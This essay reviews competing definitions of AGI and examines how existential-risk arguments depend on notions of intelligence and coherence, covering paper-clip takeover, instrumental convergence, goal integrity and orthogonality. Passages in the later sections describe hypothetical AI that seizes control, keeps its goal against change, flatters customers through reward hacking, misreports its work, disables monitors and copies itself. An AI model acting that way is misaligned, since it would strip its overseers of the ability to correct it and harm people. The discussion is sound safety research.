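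Aguilera Briones gives a leading example from each family a high, partial or low rating on five criteria:

1. Does it provide a definite test?
2. Does it require breadth, in a way that nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
3. Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it say exactly whom or what the system must match?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

None of the definitions got the highest rating on all five. Aguilera Briones also records who wrote each definition, who benefits from the result of applying it, who decides whether a system meets it and who may change it. Governments often adopt definitions that companies or foreign institutions wrote. Aguilera Briones calls a country's capacity to examine, contest and revise these definitions "definitional sovereignty".

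As a test, Aguilera Briones took the common argument that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and applied each family's standard to evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | What counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a set of tasks | Yes, if one accepts that the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Ability to do most paid work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
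| Levels | Position on scales of performance and breadth | No, since the systems were only "emerging" |
| Human ability profile | A full range of human abilities | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | No, because the best competition entry solved only 24 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

A sixth position rejects any threshold and so gives no verdict. The claim sounds convincing partly because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult", which Hendrycks and colleagues use for a much harder standard. Their standard requires a system to match the adult in every domain, while the claim requires only that it beat the adult on many tasks.

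The test is limited because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, worded the claim and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones says that others still need to try the method. The evidence is also out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That score is not strictly comparable with the competition result, but a low score on those puzzles is no longer a good reason to deny that the best models have general intelligence. A supporter of Chollet's definition would now have to ask how much training data the newer models needed to reach 85 per cent.

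Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of a family of definitions. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116. Recent progress has probably made both forecasts out of date, but the experts still gave dates 69 years apart for two very similar descriptions.

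### The cases for and against

The best-known recent case that AI already has general intelligence appeared in the journal *Nature*, by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen who defines intelligence by prediction). *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) summarises and criticises their argument. Chen and colleagues consider increasingly demanding levels of performance and conclude that the leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. They concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities, but maintain that performance should decide the matter. People judge each other this way too, as when a teacher can tell that a pupil is bright without a brain scan. Success on a wide range of tests strengthens the case, because a trick that explains success on one test is unlikely to explain success on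 hundreds.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that a series of tests is only as good as the tests in it. They point out that systems that had mastered the first ARC-AGI puzzles scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, though that example is now out of date because newer models score higher.

Their stronger objection is that a test score reflects both ability and previous exposure to the material. Failing an exam in a subject she has never studied doesn't show that an adult is unintelligent. Likewise, a model may pass because its training data included similar questions, and outsiders can't check because companies keep the data secret. This is a good reason to doubt many individual scores, but it doesn't explain well how models succeed on problems that nobody had solved before. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems can solve research-level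 mathematics problems while making elementary mistakes elsewhere.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu also think that a system's internal workings matter. Their "True Intelligence" requires, among other things, combined senses, a single structure of knowledge that the system can revise without retraining, and a layer that coordinates its parts. By definition, then, it involves a good deal of internal coordination. They call this definition a stipulation, so a model that fails it could still have general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense.

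The dispute mixes questions that evidence could answer with others that depend on what one wants the word to mean.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Had the model seen similar test questions in training? | Access to the training data |
| Can it learn a new job over several months and remember it? | A long trial |
| Do its test results carry over to unfamiliar work? | Trials on new tasks |
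| May it use notes and search engines? | A choice of definition |
| Must it think in a humanlike way? | A choice of definition |
| Must it match an average adult, a well-educated one or an expert? | A choice of definition |

Nguyen finds the same mixture in older disagreements. Researchers who studied GPT-4 thought one could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete AGI, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat. Nguyen suggests that the two sides had different facets of intelligence in mind, and that separate words for the facets would make such debates clearer, much as Chalmers's subscripts do. That explains only part of the conflict, because LeCun also claimed that the systems could not plan or reason well, and researchers can test that claim whatever anyone means by "intelligence".

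### Contested concepts and moving goalposts

Giving each meaning its own word may not end the dispute if people are competing for the original word. In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People use the word for such a concept to express approval, and what they approve of has several parts that they can weigh differently. New cases can change how they apply the word, and each side knows that others use it differently and defends its own use against theirs. One person may deny that a very unequal country is a democracy, while another thinks that fair elections are enough. They could agree to say "democracy₁" and "democracy₂", but both would still want the approval that goes with the plain word.

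Gallie also thought that the rival uses had to derive from a shared original example. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the concept of AGI meets this condition, but thinks it meets enough of Gallie's other conditions that more evidence about AI's abilities won't end the argument. This prediction is plausible as long as AI systems meet some definitions and fail others. If a system met all of them, there would be much less to argue about, even without agreement on which was best.

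Sceptics and enthusiasts accuse each other of unfairly changing the criteria for intelligence. Nguyen observes that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard, which supports the complaint against sceptics. Enthusiasts can shift the criteria in AI's favour by choosing which tasks count after seeing what the systems are good at.

Changing a definition can be legitimate. If a system passes a test without the ability the test was meant to detect, a better test corrects a mistake. ARC-AGI's makers introduced harder puzzles after systems had beaten the first set by using enormous amounts of computation. They did this openly and gave their reasons, but scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable. The charge of cheating is more serious when someone changes the standard after seeing a result, applies the new one to that same result and has no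 reason for the change except the verdict. A financial interest in the verdict is a reason to check a definition carefully, but it doesn't make the definition bad.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI affected Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to an AGI. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

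According to a December 2024 report in The Information, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is a poor definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Conversely, a machine as versatile as any person might fail the test if competitors sold similar machines cheaply.

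The clause also gave the companies opposite interests, since OpenAI stood to gain from a definition that was easy to meet and Microsoft from one that was hard to meet. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, while its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

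Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms two months later. Under the agreement announced on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or explain why the companies changed the terms. Aguilera Briones notes that the published documents also leave it unclear whether the expert panel still has any role.

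## How the argument about AI risk depends on the definitions

Definitions of intelligence and coherence also affect how dangerous people expect AI to be. The best-known argument that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) is about "superintelligent" machines. Some critics think the argument works only if the definition of "superintelligent" includes a kind of coherence. Others think the meaning of "intelligence" changes between premises.

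### The argument and Sohl-Dickstein's objection

Sohl-Dickstein sketches the argument like this:

1. Researchers will build machines as intelligent as the most intelligent people.
2. They, or the machines themselves, will then build superintelligent machines, which are much more intelligent than any person or institution.
3. A superintelligent machine will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal it has.
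4. If that goal differs even slightly from what people value, the result will be disastrous.

In the usual illustration, the owner of a paper-clip company tells such a machine to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories, because that is how to make the most paper clips. Power and resources would help with almost any other goal too, so writers on AI risk expect machines with very different goals to seek them. They call this instrumental convergence.

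Sohl-Dickstein objects that the third step assumes a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", which the first two steps do not establish. By "supercoherent" he means much more coherent than any person or institution, mostly in the sense of single-goal coherence. People do not behave like that, and the experts in his survey ranked more intelligent things as less coherent. He adds that acting only to pursue one goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He thinks an incoherent AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents or misinformation than to take over the world.

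Several critics replied that writers on AI risk have argued for the link at length, not just assumed it. One said he was planning for a world in which the first very powerful AIs are about as muddled as people. Both points are fair, but the objection still applies to the argument above, because a machine could be excellent at solving problems but poor at pursuing any goal.

### The argument without the disputed words

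Chalmers's method of barring disputed words helps here. Without "intelligent", "coherent" and their synonyms, the argument becomes:

1. Engineers will build machines that can solve almost any kind of problem better than any person or institution.
2. These machines will use enough of that ability, for long enough, to change the world in ways that people cannot prevent.
3. Some of the changes will be ones that people would badly want to avoid.
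4. Together, these changes will kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future.

The parties could argue about any of these sentences, so they disagree about more than words. They disagree most about how much ability the machines will waste and whether the harm they do will add up to a catastrophe. The new version doesn't include the claim that everything a machine does must serve one unchanging goal. A single goal would make the catastrophe more likely, but the parties also disagree about whether the catastrophe requires one.

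Changing the definition of intelligence moves this disagreement to another step of the argument without resolving it. If intelligence means capability, it is easier to believe that engineers will build superintelligent machines, but someone still has to show that the machines will be effective. Defining intelligence as competence makes superintelligent machines effective by definition, but then someone has to show that engineers will build any. *Disentangling competence and intelligence* holds that Legg and Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence describes competence. Anyone who uses that definition can therefore dismiss Sohl-Dickstein's objection to the third step, but the same objection then applies to the second.

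### Amoebas and people

The essayist Gwern answered Sohl-Dickstein with a parody in which amoebas worry about humans. Some fear that a powerful human, told by a factory owner to produce as much clean food as possible, will wipe out amoebas with bleach and soap. A sceptical amoeba replies that this assumes humans are supercoherent. It argues that amoebas are the smartest creatures they know of, yet are still a hot mess. It adds that a survey suggests smarter creatures are even messier, so amoebas have little to fear from humans.

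The sceptical amoeba is wrong, because people kill amoebas all the time, often without noticing, by cleaning a drain. Gwern also points out that the US Congress may have ranked near the bottom for coherence in the survey, but it passes laws that bind Sohl-Dickstein, Gwern and probably most of their readers. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM considers Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 essay.

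The parody shows that an agent can harm others more coherent than itself. Sohl-Dickstein never denied this, and he expects incoherent AI to do some harm. He claims that one particular disaster, the superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal, is unlikely. The parody is also weaker evidence about extinction than about harm, since people have killed countless amoebas but amoebas still live almost everywhere.

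The dodo is a better example for Gwern's purpose. Sailors who landed on Mauritius in the seventeenth century hunted the birds, and their ships brought rats and pigs that ate the eggs. Within about a century the dodos were extinct, though nobody had set out to exterminate them and the sailors had no common plan. A more powerful species can therefore wipe out a weaker one without pursuing any single goal.

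Gwern allows that a weaker version of the objection might survive, in which incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. But anyone who argues this has to say how much less dangerous. Estimates of an agent's power may also already account for its incoherence. For example, if we judge what a government can do by what governments have done, we have already allowed for their quarrels and reversals and should not count them again.

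### Intelligence multiplied by coherence

Another critic defined "general competence" as intelligence multiplied by coherence and suggested substituting it for "intelligence" throughout the usual arguments. Suppose an AI's intelligence rises from 10 to 100 while its coherence falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Its competence rises from 8 to 40, but the ability it wastes also rises, from 2 to 60. Observers might well call it more of a mess than before, even though it gets five times as much done. Its coherence would have to fall below 0.08 to make it less competent than it was at the start.

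Sohl-Dickstein proposed nearly the same formula. He described an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, and accepted that effective capability could rise while coherence fell. He and his critic therefore agree about the arithmetic, but neither knows how fast coherence falls as ability grows, or whether it falls at all.

The formula is a useful illustration but a doubtful measure. Nobody has a scale on which one machine is exactly ten times as intelligent as another. Multiplication also implies that enough extra ability can always make up for a loss of coherence, which is wrong for long tasks that a single lapse can ruin.

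The formula also leaves out whether an agent's efforts serve one goal or many. "Coherence" here means the share of its ability that an agent does not waste, which is closer to internal coordination than to having a single goal. A machine with a competence of 40, divided equally among twenty unrelated aims, puts only 2 towards each. A weaker machine that puts its whole competence of 8 into one aim does four times as much for that aim as the first machine does for any of its own. Sohl-Dickstein could say that only the second machine resembles the one in the paper-clip story. However, if all twenty aims require money, computers and freedom from interference, the first machine may put most of its 40 into getting those. Instrumental convergence could make a machine with many aims act, for a time, much like a machine with one.

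A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that an agent can choose how much effort to put into becoming more coherent. It may get more of what it wants by tolerating some incoherence, and could still permanently disempower a less intelligent but more coherent rival. The commenter expects an agent with unlimited aims to work harder on its coherence early on, because it has longer to benefit. This hypothesis is plausible, but the commenter gives no evidence for it.

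### Influence on the world

One can also reply without using either word, by considering how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Humans may act inconsistently, but they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly ever come about by accident. On this view, a system with too much influence will kill us if we cannot choose what it brings about, whether or not it counts as coherent.

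Focusing on influence is a good way to avoid arguments about words, but influence alone is too broad. A hurricane has enormous influence but no aim, and it doesn't adapt when people board up their windows and leave. A machine that changed its plans in response to people's defences would be far more dangerous, but it would need some ability to keep to an aim. Building roads and helicopters also requires thousands of people to coordinate their work. The reply therefore still depends on some coherence, though no more than people have.

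That may be enough. One reader of the 2023 essay commented that a "second species" could kill or confine us with only human levels of coherence. Human history gives some support to this. The Spaniards who conquered the Inca empire in the 1530s were soon fighting a civil war among themselves, and Spain still ruled Peru for almost three centuries. (The Incas had just fought a civil war too, and European diseases had killed many of them, so the conquerors' advantage was not only one of ability.)

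Another commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the case for AI risk without mentioning coherence. The commenter argues that almost any mind has opinions about how things should be, and that if you live beside an anthill and are much more capable than the colony, the ants' opinions will not count for long. The commenter thinks it is a serious mistake to treat an argument against coherence as a good argument against AI risk, but an understandable one, because writers on AI risk have put so much emphasis on something they call coherence.

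### Whether inconsistent failures add up

Sohl-Dickstein argues that the failures of incoherent machines are easier to notice and less likely to accumulate. This is a better answer to these replies than the claim that such machines are harmless. A supercoherent machine with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with ours, whereas he expects incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development. He also expects that if a model's errors are mostly inconsistent, its copies will not all share an unwanted goal.

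Rare failures are harder to notice than frequent ones, and people can miss them even without deception. A machine that fails at random on one task in 10,000 will complete a test of 100 tasks without failing about 99 per cent of the time. If a company then gives it a million tasks, it will fail about 100 times. If the failures are small, people can learn from the first few and correct the machine, but if one of them releases a dangerous virus, people may notice too late.

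Whether failures accumulate depends on whether one can undo another. Suppose 10,000 copies of a bookkeeping program each make a one-dollar error. If the errors all go the same way, the accounts will be wrong by $10,000, but if each is equally likely to go either way, they will typically be wrong by only about $100. Now suppose 10,000 copies of a maintenance program each wreck a different water pump. The damage adds up even if the pumps are picked at random, because wrecking one pump doesn't repair another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by one machine, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society.

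Sohl-Dickstein's answer is strongest when applied to a takeover. A takeover that required thousands of copies to prepare in secret for years would be very unlikely to succeed if the copies' aims differed and kept changing. But the long-term plan might come from a person or from other software that coordinates the copies, as the land registry's procedures coordinated its clerks.

Sohl-Dickstein also makes an exception for goals that a model learns in training. Suppose a company trains a model to get high ratings from customers, and the model learns to flatter them. Every copy will flatter customers, and the harm will add up. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues conclude that if capable AI tends to be a "hot mess", research on reward hacking and badly chosen training goals becomes relatively more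 important. This makes their position closer to their critics' than the phrase "hot mess" suggests, because a machine that consistently pursued a badly chosen training goal would be the sort of machine their critics fear.

### What evidence would decide

The 2026 measurements compared repeated attempts at the same task, so they cannot show whether a model's failures on different tasks serve the same goal. Researchers could test for this. If a model that misreports its work in one task also disables a monitor in another and copies itself in a third, the failures may all help it avoid correction, even if each happens occasionally. If the unwanted actions don't help each other, that would support Sohl-Dickstein's view.

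An experiment could also test how much coherence an agent needs to do serious damage. Researchers could instruct AI agents to take control of a simulated company while people try to stop them. They could then make some agents less coherent, perhaps by changing their instructions at random intervals, and compare the damage. If a very capable but incoherent agent still took control from a less capable, more coherent defender, that would support Gwern. If a small loss of coherence made even the most capable agents fail, that would support the objection, at least for attacks of that kind.

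Sohl-Dickstein also wrote that we should worry more about machines that pursue a wrong goal if intelligence and coherence start rising together. By some measures the two already rise together, since more capable models have fewer cycles in their preferences and can finish longer tasks, but neither trend shows that a model has a single goal. This warning sign is of little use until someone specifies which kind of coherence to measure.

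### Two senses of "intelligence"

A parallel charge concerns the word "intelligence" itself. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises:

1. Engineers may realistically create superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The second premise is a simplified form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, where a final goal is one that the agent wants for its own sake. If both premises are true, a superintelligent machine might have a goal that is fatal to us, and we could not stop it.

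Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only in different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given. If Müller and Cannon are right, the argument is invalid because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises.

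Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program is superhuman at chess but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it would never try to seize the power supply. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must also decide which battles are worth fighting.

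They illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The risk argument, they say, requires the machine to reach some thoughts but not others:

| Thoughts the machine must reach | Thoughts it must not reach |
|---|---|
| I cannot win if somebody turns me off | Some things matter more than winning at Go |
| I could win by bribing my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable |
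| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

A machine clever enough to have the thoughts on the left should also be clever enough to have those on the right, so Müller and Cannon consider the line between them arbitrary.

### Considering a thought and acting on it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could consider every thought in the table without accepting them all. Greater intelligence makes one less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it is also false that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal.

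If "bad" means something else, such as "causing suffering", the machine may agree that the killing is bad and not care. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, wrote that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. Another borrowed an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Chess and suicide chess have nearly the same rules but opposite goals, and a player can't learn which goal to have by studying the rules.

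Häggström also explains why a machine that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. Suppose a paper-clip maximiser considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can judge the change only by the number of paper clips that would result. Changing its goal would almost always lead to fewer paper clips, so it keeps the goal it has. Writers on AI risk call this tendency goal integrity. The exceptions are odd cases. For instance, a more powerful machine might promise to maintain a mountain of 100 quadrillion paper clips if the maximiser changed its goal, and to destroy every paper clip it could find if the maximiser refused.

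This is a strong reply for a machine with one clear final goal, but Sohl-Dickstein doubts that intelligent machines will have one. A machine with several conflicting aims has no single standard for judging a change, so it might well revise its aims when it reflects on them. Häggström himself suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want. If highly capable machines are similarly confused, goal integrity will protect their goals less well. But revising their goals wouldn't make them kind. Grace expects agents that resolve their conflicts to end up close to where they started, and a machine torn between making paper clips and making staples would probably settle on a mixture of both.

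Häggström admits to some circularity in his argument. When a biologist asked him why the maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and adopt it, he answered that a machine that did so never really had the goal of maximising paper clips. This makes goal integrity partly true by definition. He also assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which Müller and Cannon question.

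Häggström concedes that the argument about AI risk would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Even then we might not be safe, because if the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, a superintelligence might convert our bodies into something that could feel more of it. Since nobody knows whether the three claims are true, Häggström concludes that the possibility lowers the risk but does not remove it.

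Other commenters pointed out that Andrew Wiles spent years on Fermat's last theorem, while other intelligent people have devoted themselves to religion or genocide. These cases show that human-level general intelligence is compatible with very different long-term goals. They are weaker evidence about minds far more intelligent than ours, though it is hard to see why greater intelligence alone would make an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist prefer the same country.

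Another way to test the charge of equivocation is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". The first claim is then that engineers may build a machine that outdoes people at planning, persuasion, invention and keeping itself running, and that people might be unable to stop it. The second is that the machine could do all this in the service of almost any final goal. Both claims are about the same machine, so the argument does not have to equivocate. Müller and Cannon can still make a substantive objection to the second claim, which is that a machine able to do all these things would also improve its goals. They have shown that this is possible, but have given little reason to expect it.

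### How much the orthogonality thesis has to establish

The orthogonality thesis has several versions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each such combination is possible in at least one environment. The mountain of paper clips is a counterexample only to the strong version. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that all pairings are about equally likely.

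For the risk argument, it is enough that the ways engineers actually train machines have a substantial chance of producing a dangerous goal. The argument does not require all goals to be equally likely, but it does require more than the possibility of a murderous superintelligence, because that possibility tells us little about whether engineers will build one.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the paper-clip story is highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is inherently full of values, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable point about how animals came to have both, and it counts against treating all pairings of intelligence and values as equally likely. But it does not show that a capable machine's values would be good for us, since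 a tiger's intelligence is also full of values and tigers can be dangerous to people. Moreover, machines learn from human text and designers' rewards, not from a need to survive.

### Words, facts and useful concepts

Some of these disagreements are only about words. If two people agree about everything a brilliant but incoherent machine will do, whether they call it superintelligent doesn't affect our safety. The same is true of whether they say a Go machine that never questions its goal has "general" intelligence. Other questions are empirical, such as how much ability future machines will waste and whether the unwanted actions of different copies will reinforce each other. Whether moral knowledge must motivate whoever has it may be what Chalmers calls a bedrock dispute, since it is neither verbal nor empirical in any ordinary way.

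Which concept to use depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants an AI to calculate doses needs to know how often it makes mistakes and whether repeated checks would catch them, so both total error and error-incoherence are useful. A government that wants to know whether a machine could seize power should ask how competent it is at long tasks when people resist, because that competence already takes into account any effort the machine wastes. Someone who wants to predict whether a machine will change its own goals needs to know whether its preferences conflict. In Carnap's terms, each concept is fruitful for its own purpose, and a finding about one is evidence about another only if someone has shown that the two are correlated.
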